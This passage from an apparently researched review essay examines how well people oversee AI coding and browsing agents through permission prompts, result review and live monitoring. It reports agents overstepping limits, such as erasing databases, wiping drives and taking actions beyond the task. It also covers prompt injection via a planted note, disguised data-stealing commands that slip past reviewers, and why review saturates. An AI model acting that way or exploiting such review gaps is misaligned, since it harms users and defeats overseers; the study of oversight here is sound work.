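When people have to check a chain of steps, they may also be more likely to check something easier instead. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers rarely watched an agent's steps as it worked. When they reviewed the result, several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. A judge can misread a risk score, but the score doesn't come with a separate plan that the judge could mistake for it.

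An agent's user has a clear advantage as its overseer because they know what they wanted and can recognize a result that isn't it. But they also want the job finished, which is why Mitchell and colleagues recommend an overseer who doesn't benefit from approval. This conflict of interest matters most when the harm would fall on others. A user whose agent handles customers' accounts is in much the same position as the bankers in the European Commission experiment, who put their company's interests ahead of fairness to applicants.

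Unlike judges setting bail, people supervising agents can use tests to find some errors before a decision takes effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills used a coding agent to write short functions, which had to pass a set of checks before handover. Participants readily identified faults that made the checks fail. When faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

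A failed check seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small, but they fit the premise about attention. Tests therefore make supervision easier without removing the need for it, and a passed test can give the same false assurance that critics fear from human approval.

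A more serious difference is that developers can often contain an agent's mistakes. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Some also listed things the agent must never delete, or tried it first in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach the real system. Nobody can try out a detention order this way. But the advantage ends once the agent can reach live systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the coding agent of the software company Replit, which erased databases, as an example of an irreversible error. A user who can undo every file edit may supervise the agent badly for months without much harm, then lose a database because they missed one command.

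### Three positions and how to test them

The critique would transfer unchanged if approving an agent's action were simply another case of reviewing a machine's output. Evidence for this would have to come from easy conditions, where reviewers have one action to judge, plenty of time and an agent no more capable than they are. If they still approved faulty actions about as often as sound ones, speed and volume wouldn't be needed to explain the failure. Researchers would have to measure how often reviewers refused sound actions as well as faulty ones, since someone who refuses at random also catches some errors. Better information would also have to make little difference, which already looks doubtful given the Allegheny findings.

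Mitchell and colleagues hold that the critique applies with greater force to agents. If they are right, reviewers should do worse as prompts multiply, as the agent works faster and as it becomes more capable than they are. A study could test this by giving similar people the same faulty command among ten prompts or three hundred. If people caught it much less often among three hundred, that would support the stronger critique, but it would also suggest a remedy, because an organisation can reduce the number of prompts.

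Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. Testing this would take a longer study that measures the same people's skills before and after months of using agents, ideally against a group that kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues further suggest that developers could make matters worse by training agents on users' approvals. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so this training could lead agents to write more summaries like these. Evidence for this proposed mechanism would be agents becoming more persuasive to tired reviewers without becoming more accurate.

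The opposing view is that the critique doesn't apply to agents because supervising them is a different task, less like being a judge with a score than an engineer who sets limits, runs tests and keeps backups. The newer meta-analysis gives this view some support, since people and AI did better together in experiments where they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The view would have more direct support if supervised agents were shown to do less damage than unsupervised ones, even when their supervisors are poor at answering individual prompts.

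That comparison has to separate the reviewer's effect from the effect of other safeguards. If a sandbox prevents damage while nobody is watching, that isn't evidence that human review works. Green could accept such a result without changing his position, because his claim is about human judgment at the moment of decision. A fair test would give two groups of agents the same sandbox, tests and backups, but give only one group a human supervisor. The result may well differ by job. A developer with thorough tests and saved files could do well, but that would tell us little about how an office worker would do with an agent that sends payments.

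Older studies can't settle which of these positions is right, but researchers can also study agents directly. Khosrowi discusses the extrapolator's circle, in which learning whether a new setting is similar enough requires knowing so much about that setting that the original study becomes redundant. It is a serious problem when deciding whether to send bed nets to a place that has never had them, but less serious here, because people already supervise agents and researchers can plant a faulty command in a sandbox without hurting anyone. The welfare and court studies are most useful for deciding what such experiments should vary, especially the reviewer's independent information and ability relative to the machine. A more capable agent released next year would still be a new setting, so its users couldn't assume that this year's catch rates applied.

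## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

The simplest test is to slip a dangerous command into an ordinary session and see whether the person refuses it. Anthropic reported an experiment like this in August 2026, in the article announcing that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default in Claude Code. The human reviewers did very poorly. In smaller studies, people have caught half or even three quarters of an agent's unsafe requests, so it matters a lot why the results differ.

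### Anthropic's experiment

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

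Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
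| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If rejection by either the tester or the check had been enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check stopped on its own (89.0%).

Testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, which gives little support to a common reason for keeping a person as a backup, that people and machines make different mistakes. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, not 6. The most likely explanation is that some commands were harder than others to recognize as dangerous, both for people and for the check.

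Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more permission prompts, and it's what we would expect from Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, and presumably nearly all of those prompts are harmless. If the testers refused routine commands at a similar rate, then late in a session they refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than routine ones.

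But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. A better test of fatigue would plant several dangerous commands throughout each tester's session.

The setting was also artificial in ways that could push the result in either direction. The project didn't belong to the testers, so they had little reason to study the prompts. Some may have noticed the dangerous command and approved it anyway, which the experiment couldn't detect because it recorded only what they clicked. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than many real ones. The lack of a personal stake could explain why the catch rate was low overall, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell from 17%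 to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it built the check, ran the comparison and published it to justify a change to its own product. This matters more for the check's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%. A company could easily, even without meaning to, choose commands of the kind its check was designed to block, but it's harder to see how that choice would stop people from refusing a plainly dangerous command. The comparison is also incomplete, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% and the article doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the check refused during the experiment.

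Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment. Willison, a software developer who wrote about it on his blog, found it easy to believe that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. He worried about the 11% of dangerous commands that the check would have let through.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where users did have something to lose. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This fits the experiment, but the difference may not be due to the approval mode. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have done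 so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't accident rates for ordinary use.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

The same article reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many users are clicking through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of an agent's requests if 1% were dangerous.

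Suppose that a share *p* of requests is dangerous, and that a reviewer catches a share *c* of those and also refuses a share *f* of the safe ones. The approval rate is then

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. A reviewer who catches all of them, and also refuses 2% of the safe requests because they want the job done differently, approves 97.0% of requests. A reviewer who catches none of them and refuses 3% of the safe requests also approves 97.0%. The approval rate therefore can't tell us whether users catch dangerous requests. We can infer only that if more than 3% of requests were dangerous, users must have approved some of them.

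Users reject far more of the plans that Claude Code proposes, about 39%, so they don't approve everything the agent suggests. But people turn down plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests. The gap between 39% and 3% is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous commands get through.

Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A careful reviewer's catch rate is largely irrelevant for these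 users, because much of the time nobody is reviewing the agent's actions.

### Studies in which people did better

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people make better decisions when an approval prompt shows them more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look ordinary, and the request is wrong only because of what the agent did several steps earlier.

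Eighty volunteers each judged 12 approval requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The simplest display gave a short description of the action, and people who saw it approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done reduced it to 32.5%. The last display contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. People who used it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

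Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it better is uncertain, because after adjustment Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that the last display was no better than the plain log, or slightly worse. Each group had only 20 people, and the analysis was exploratory. Even so, the share of unsafe requests that people approved fell from 55% to 24.2%, a large drop that counts against the idea that the critique applies unchanged to agents. If it did, better information would make little difference, and people would approve unsafe requests about as often as safe ones. But even with the barest prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests and only 8.3% of the safe ones.

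People without technical backgrounds can also tell overreaching actions from necessary ones, at least for everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones.

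Some of the approvals that count as failures here were probably reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to, but many travellers would welcome the call. If that call is excluded, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. Only seven people let the agent post about the trip. But catching an action that goes beyond the task isn't quite the same as catching a dangerous one, and a person may approve a $12 insurance policy simply because they want it.

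scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game with about 409,000 decisions. Players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some were malicious. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. The players were volunteers, many of whom probably came from a technology forum that had discussed the game, so they may have known more about security than most users. About 35% caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

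| Test | Share of requests that were unsafe | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | No figure |
| Hossain and colleagues, barest prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked history | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

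The obvious difference is how often danger came up. In the three more encouraging tests, between a third and a half of the requests were unsafe, which constantly reminded people to look for trouble. Their task was also to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were there to write code and were interrupted by the prompts. Anthropic's setup is much closer to how people use a coding agent, which is the main reason to give the 13.6% more weight as an estimate for ordinary use, despite the conflict of interest.

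Refusals of safe requests support the same conclusion. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. Someone who performed as well as the volunteers with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study would stop seven or eight of the dangerous requests, but would also refuse about 140 safe ones. Real users of Claude Code refuse about 30 of every 1,000 requests, for any reason. Either they are much better than the volunteers at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, or they are much less suspicious. The second seems far more likely, and it would be a sensible response to a tool that rarely does anything wrong. If so, the higher catch rates depend on a level of suspicion that few people would keep up at work.

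So the critics are right about permission prompts as people normally use them, but partly for a different reason than in the studies of risk scores. Green and Chen's participants couldn't tell a good prediction from a bad one even when judging predictions was their whole task. People reviewing an agent's requests can often tell a safe one from a dangerous one if they have the relevant facts and expect trouble, but it is hard to get them to check.

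### Dangers that a prompt doesn't show

Even an attentive reviewer can only judge what the prompt shows. Players of the scalex.dev game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the computer. They missed 35% of commands that read files unrelated to the agent's task, such as stored passwords for cloud services.

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". The command looks like a routine request to measure a program's size, but in the game the script also sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the agent's log just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

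Players also wrongly blocked a harmless command 45% of the time. It deletes a folder of build output, which developers do routinely before rebuilding a program, but it begins with the same letters as the command that wipes a computer. Players seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked, which works well against crude accidents but badly against anything disguised. This suggests that tests built on "clearly dangerous" commands, like Anthropic's, could overstate how well people would catch less obvious ones.

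Public complaints about agents that damage files give some idea of what happens outside a game. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is developers' name for letting an agent run without asking permission.) The agents had wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. In the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss.

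Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information to judge it (a few reports fall into both groups). In a typical uninformative prompt, the agent asks to run a file called setup.py. The name is harmless and common, but approving the command means approving everything in the file, which the prompt doesn't show. Some other prompts showed everything, but as a dense line of code that few people could interpret at a glance.

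These counts don't measure how often approval works, because people post about an agent that deleted their files, not about the time they refused a bad command. Eighty-three of the reports also describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues do establish that the two failures reinforce each other. When prompts are frequent and contain little information, users have a good reason to turn them off, and then nobody sees even an obviously destructive command before it runs.

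### Mistakes in finished work

Many users let an agent finish and then decide whether to accept the result. This gives them more time and more to look at than a permission prompt does. But instead of noticing a dangerous command, they have to find a fault that nobody has pointed out.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults in an agent's code. Laziness explains little of this, since in 65 of the 71 tasks people went beyond running the required checks to evaluate the code. In 23 tasks the extra evaluation was generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to "check" its work. In 40, they examined something specific to the task.

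One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A person could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would reveal it. Across all the tasks, people produced evidence that revealed the fault 35 times. They misread the evidence five times, and four other times they recognized the fault but failed to fix it. They fixed the fault in the remaining 26 cases, plus two where they found it another way. People failed most often at the start, when they had to work out what might be wrong.

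More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The participants who most needed an agent's help were therefore the least able to check its work. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference.

People were usually sure of the faulty code they accepted, so their confidence was almost useless for judging whether the code was correct. Halfway through the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Average confidence on tasks with hidden faults barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, but participants went from fixing 10 of 36 faults to fixing 18 of 35. They didn't check more often after the feedback, but more of their checks were aimed at the right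 thing.

This result is more hopeful than Green and Chen's, whose participants got worse when they learned what each defendant had done. People can learn to look for the cause of a fault in code, but they learn very little about the next defendant from one defendant's rearrest. Practice with the interface may explain some of the improvement, though. Fix rates also ranged from 8% for one fault to 75% for the refund fault, so the overall rate of 39% could have been much higher or lower with different faults.

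People took extra care after a visible failure, but that care seemed to fade after one task with correct code. This evidence comes from only six people, so it justifies little more than a larger experiment. If the pattern holds up, it would be a problem for supervising reliable agents, since they give users few visible failures to learn from.

A better display might help people find faults. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants judged a web-browsing agent's answers to research questions, and half of the answers were wrong. For some questions, they saw the standard record of the agent's steps and screenshots, and for others, a new display that also listed what the question required, what the agent had assumed, and whether it had met each requirement.

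The new display made people quicker when they caught an error, at about 230 seconds instead of 271. But it didn't help them catch more errors, as the reported figures work out at 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, the participants liked the new display and felt surer while missing just as many errors, which is the kind of false comfort that critics of human oversight worry about.

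Extra information helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers but not these participants, possibly because it came from a different source. Hossain and colleagues' display used a separate record of what the agent had done, not the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based theirs on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The Allegheny call screeners had a similar advantage to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, because they could look at original records that didn't depend on the faulty tool. The tasks also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test, which would be easy to run by changing only where the display gets its facts.

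### Watching an agent work

The remaining option is to watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on their own and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing eight others. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

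People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation in the experiment more often when they supervised the agent than when they browsed alone. They avoided two less often when supervising, and everyone avoided the other four either way.

However, much of this success was due to the agent. Tang and colleagues had already tested Operator by itself, and it had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations. On those tasks, supervisors mostly just had to let it continue. On the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the outcome depended on the person. Those five had the lowest success rates in the supervised condition. People avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, from 82% for a confusingly worded consent box to 25% for a page that made creating an account look compulsory.

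That average is better than the 33% that people managed on the same five manipulations when browsing alone. Supervising may have helped, perhaps because people were quick to refuse when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as skipping the terms and conditions. The individual percentages are rough, since there were only about 11 people for each manipulation in each condition. But the result is evidence against the idea that adding a person always makes things worse. A reviewer who catches half of the manipulations that the agent couldn't handle alone has some value, though a law that assumed reviewers would catch nearly all of them would be badly mistaken.

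People watching the agent focused on the item it had selected and ignored the rest of the page, so they missed cheaper or better alternatives. They also noticed less of the manipulation, reporting none in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had trouble following the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions at the same time, and 13 of the 22 had to guess why it had made a choice.

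People do much worse when an attacker has compromised the agent and it never asks for approval. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants or answering email, with help from an agent the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general warning at the start, participants noticed 8.6% of the time. Those with technical expertise did no better than the others, and many people said they had been focused on finishing the task.

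A small warning beside every response raised the rate of noticing to 20%. Another group got an alert whenever the agent's output looked suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing. This should be much easier than answering ordinary permission prompts, because the alert appeared only when there was a reason for concern, but the rate was still only 25%.

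## What happens when agents act faster and more often than anyone can read?

In most of those experiments, the person at least saw the action they needed to stop. An organisation that runs many agents may not have enough people to look at every action. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 50 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, and that a person needs 30 seconds to review one action. Each hour, the agents would take 3,000 actions, which would need 25 hours of review, so reviewing them all would take 25 people working without a break. One person could review 120 actions an hour, or 4% of the total.

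If one action in a thousand is harmful, those agents take 24 harmful actions in an eight-hour day, and someone who reads a random 4% will see about one of them. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a speech in which Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success. His calculation assumes that one error ruins the whole job and nothing corrects it, which is too pessimistic for an agent that reruns its tests, and he was launching a product that enforces fixed rules on agents. Even so, a low error rate doesn't make review unnecessary when agents take thousands of actions.

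Agents already produce a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which a person gave instructions. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a typical session had about four turns. Users who seemed expert in the task got about five times as much text per instruction as novices did, so the people best able to review the work had the most to read.

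Many organisations let their agents do less between human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Someone can read ten steps, though perhaps not from dozens of agents at once. The 30 seconds per action is plenty for a request to run the tests, but it may be far too short for other actions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reviewer may also have to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it did earlier.

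*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. An organisation that can't meet this condition has to produce less, hire more reviewers or review less thoroughly. The last can most easily happen without anyone deciding on it. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Patent examiners are trained professionals, so the problem isn't confined to paid testers clicking through prompts.

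### Speed and volume

Speed shortens the time available for each decision, while volume uses up the reviewer's attention. If an agent sends a payment the moment it decides to, its supervisor has no time to review it, even though there is very little to read. If an agent slowly makes 3,000 reversible edits, the supervisor has plenty of time to check any one of them, but there are far too many to check. Hiring more reviewers helps with the edits but not with the payment. Making the agent wait for approval gives the supervisor time to review the payment, but somebody still has to read the 3,000 edit requests.

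Waiting also brings speed back in another form, because requests can pile up. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for building limits into agents' software, treats the people who answer requests as a queue. For one reviewer, and with requests arriving at random, its formula for the average wait reduces to

W = ρ / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds on average can handle 120 requests an hour, which gives these waits:

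| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait for review rises steeply even before the reviewer is fully occupied, because requests arrive in clumps and a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. Staffing for the average number of requests will therefore lead to long delays. *SARC* points out that even when the queue is stable, review can fail if the wait is longer than the period in which someone could still undo the action. The same deadline applies to a person trying to halt an agent.

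*SARC* gives the example of an agent that holds each purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes. If nobody has answered by then, the system refuses the order. This will block some good orders when the reviewers are busy. But letting orders through whenever nobody is free would remove the human check when the agents are most active.

### Why sending everything to a person can be less safe

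If people can't review everything properly, an organisation has to choose what to send them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that sending as much as possible can let more danger through, even though it seems like the cautious choice.

The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing either approval or an outright block. Turan counts all 83 as dangerous. An automated check gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring actions run, and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

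r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to fall. The slope is how much reliability they lose with each further review, and r_min is the lowest their reliability can go. With C = 25, a slope of 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 actions they review. By the fiftieth review their reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. By the sixty-fifth it is 0.2, and it stays there.

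Turan varied the share of actions that the check sent to the reviewer and counted how many dangerous ones still ran.

| Capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the reviewer got everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who gets all 125 actions judges about 60 of them at the lowest level of reliability. If the reviewer gets only 80 of the actions (64%), that number falls to about 15. The check lets some dangerous actions run unreviewed, but the fresher reviewer stops enough of the others to more than make up for it.

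This works only if the check is reasonably good at choosing. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous and evenly spaced. Turan's reviewer would stop five or six of the ten if they reviewed all 100. If the check sent only the 25 actions that looked riskiest, the reviewer would stop every dangerous one among them. The reviewer would therefore stop more dangerous actions than before if the 25 included eight of them, but fewer if they included four. Turan's own check was weak, since it had to send almost every safe action to the reviewer in order to send every dangerous one. That is partly why so much danger gets through even at the best setting.

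No people took part in the simulation, and Turan is clear that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers did even worse later, which supports the direction of Turan's curve but not its starting point. Turan's labels are also debatable. An AI model judging the same 125 actions called 87 of them safe in the role of a pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 in the role of a cautious one.

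So the percentages aren't real-world estimates. Nor is 64% a sensible target for ordinary work, where far fewer than two thirds of actions are dangerous. The mechanism is more believable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one comparison in which sending people selected cases caught about 15% more misbehaviour than spreading their attention over everything, at the same false-alarm rate.

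If Turan is right about the mechanism, requiring a person to approve every action could be worse than Green's critique suggests. Green mostly argues that this requirement adds little protection while making everyone feel safer. In Turan's model, it removes protection, because reviewing harmless requests uses up the attention needed for dangerous ones. But the model also gives more support to human review than Green does, because in it, review is useful when a person sees a small, well-chosen set of actions.

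Reviewers might become less careful under a heavy load even if they never got tired. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI-generated work as it arrives. Spending longer on an item makes the team less likely to miss an error in it, with diminishing returns, but delays everything behind it in the queue. As the queue grows, the team's best policy is to check only the riskier items and to spend less time even on those. Missed errors may later come back to the team as extra work, which makes the queue longer still.

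Reminding these reviewers to concentrate would do little good, because the workload has made skimming the efficient choice. But it may be efficient only for the team. Bartolucci and Vivo measure the harm from a missed error by the staff time needed to fix it. If an agent deletes a customer's records or leaks their data, much of the harm falls on the customer, so a team that manages its own queue sensibly could still check too little. This model is also theoretical, but it gives a reason, independent of how quickly people tire, to expect less scrutiny under heavy workloads.

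### How users cut down the number of prompts

According to Anthropic, a developer who answers every Claude Code permission prompt may face dozens or even hundreds of security decisions a day while trying to work on a project. Many users reduce the number of prompts by writing standing rules or clicking "don't ask again", and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

About half of active command-line users had written such rules for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% have rules that allow any command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which could delete files or send data to another computer. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

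Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its automated check, but another company's count is consistent with them. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) examined more than 18,000 agent settings files that developers had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. One in five developers let agents take high-risk actions with no human oversight. The exact share is uncertain because UpGuard sells security services and developers who publish their settings may differ from those who don't.

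Some of this is reasonable. A user who lets the agent run the project's tests without asking has removed a harmless prompt and saved their attention for the rest, which is the right choice under Turan's model. Other users may be working in a sandbox where the agent can't do much damage. The broad rules are harder to justify because they also remove the prompts for dangerous commands.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. The participants' decisions about permissions depended on how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. How closely they looked also depended on how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean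 that the user is tired. A "don't ask again" button can make this mistake by turning one hurried approval into a lasting rule.

Many of these users chose to stop reviewing at least some kinds of action, because reviewing them properly would have taken much of the time that the agent was saving. Staff would have the same incentive under a rule that requires approval for each action. An employer could stop them from switching the approval prompts off, but that wouldn't give them more time to read the prompts.

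### Oversight saturation

The problem grows when one organisation has many agents working together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Reviewers develop automation bias and approval fatigue, and may eventually disengage or lose the skills the job requires.

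Reid and colleagues warn that a review process can become saturated long before any particular failure gets through. A saturated process may look better than a healthy one, since reviewers answer quickly and reject little. A manager who looks only at the approval records could easily conclude that the agents have become more reliable.

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't completely solve the problem. Reid and colleagues also point out that when agents pass work to each other, their plans and reasoning are spread across many separate logs. The 25 reviewers in the opening example would each see about 4% of the actions. If one agent copies customer data into a folder and another later publishes that folder, different reviewers might approve the two steps, each with good reason, without anyone reviewing them together.

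One of their remedies is to set a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The organisation would track measures such as how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how many planted errors reviewers catch. When the load passes the limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also compare what reviewers catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have plenty of time, which would show how much the workload impairs their review. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly recommends giving people oversight duties only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

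The proposal is sensible, but it makes the agents' pace depend on how fast reviewers can work. A company that bought agents for their speed will be tempted to set the limit too high. Reid and colleagues offer a framework for managing risk and do not test whether companies would keep to such limits.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, is more pessimistic about repeated approvals. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency.

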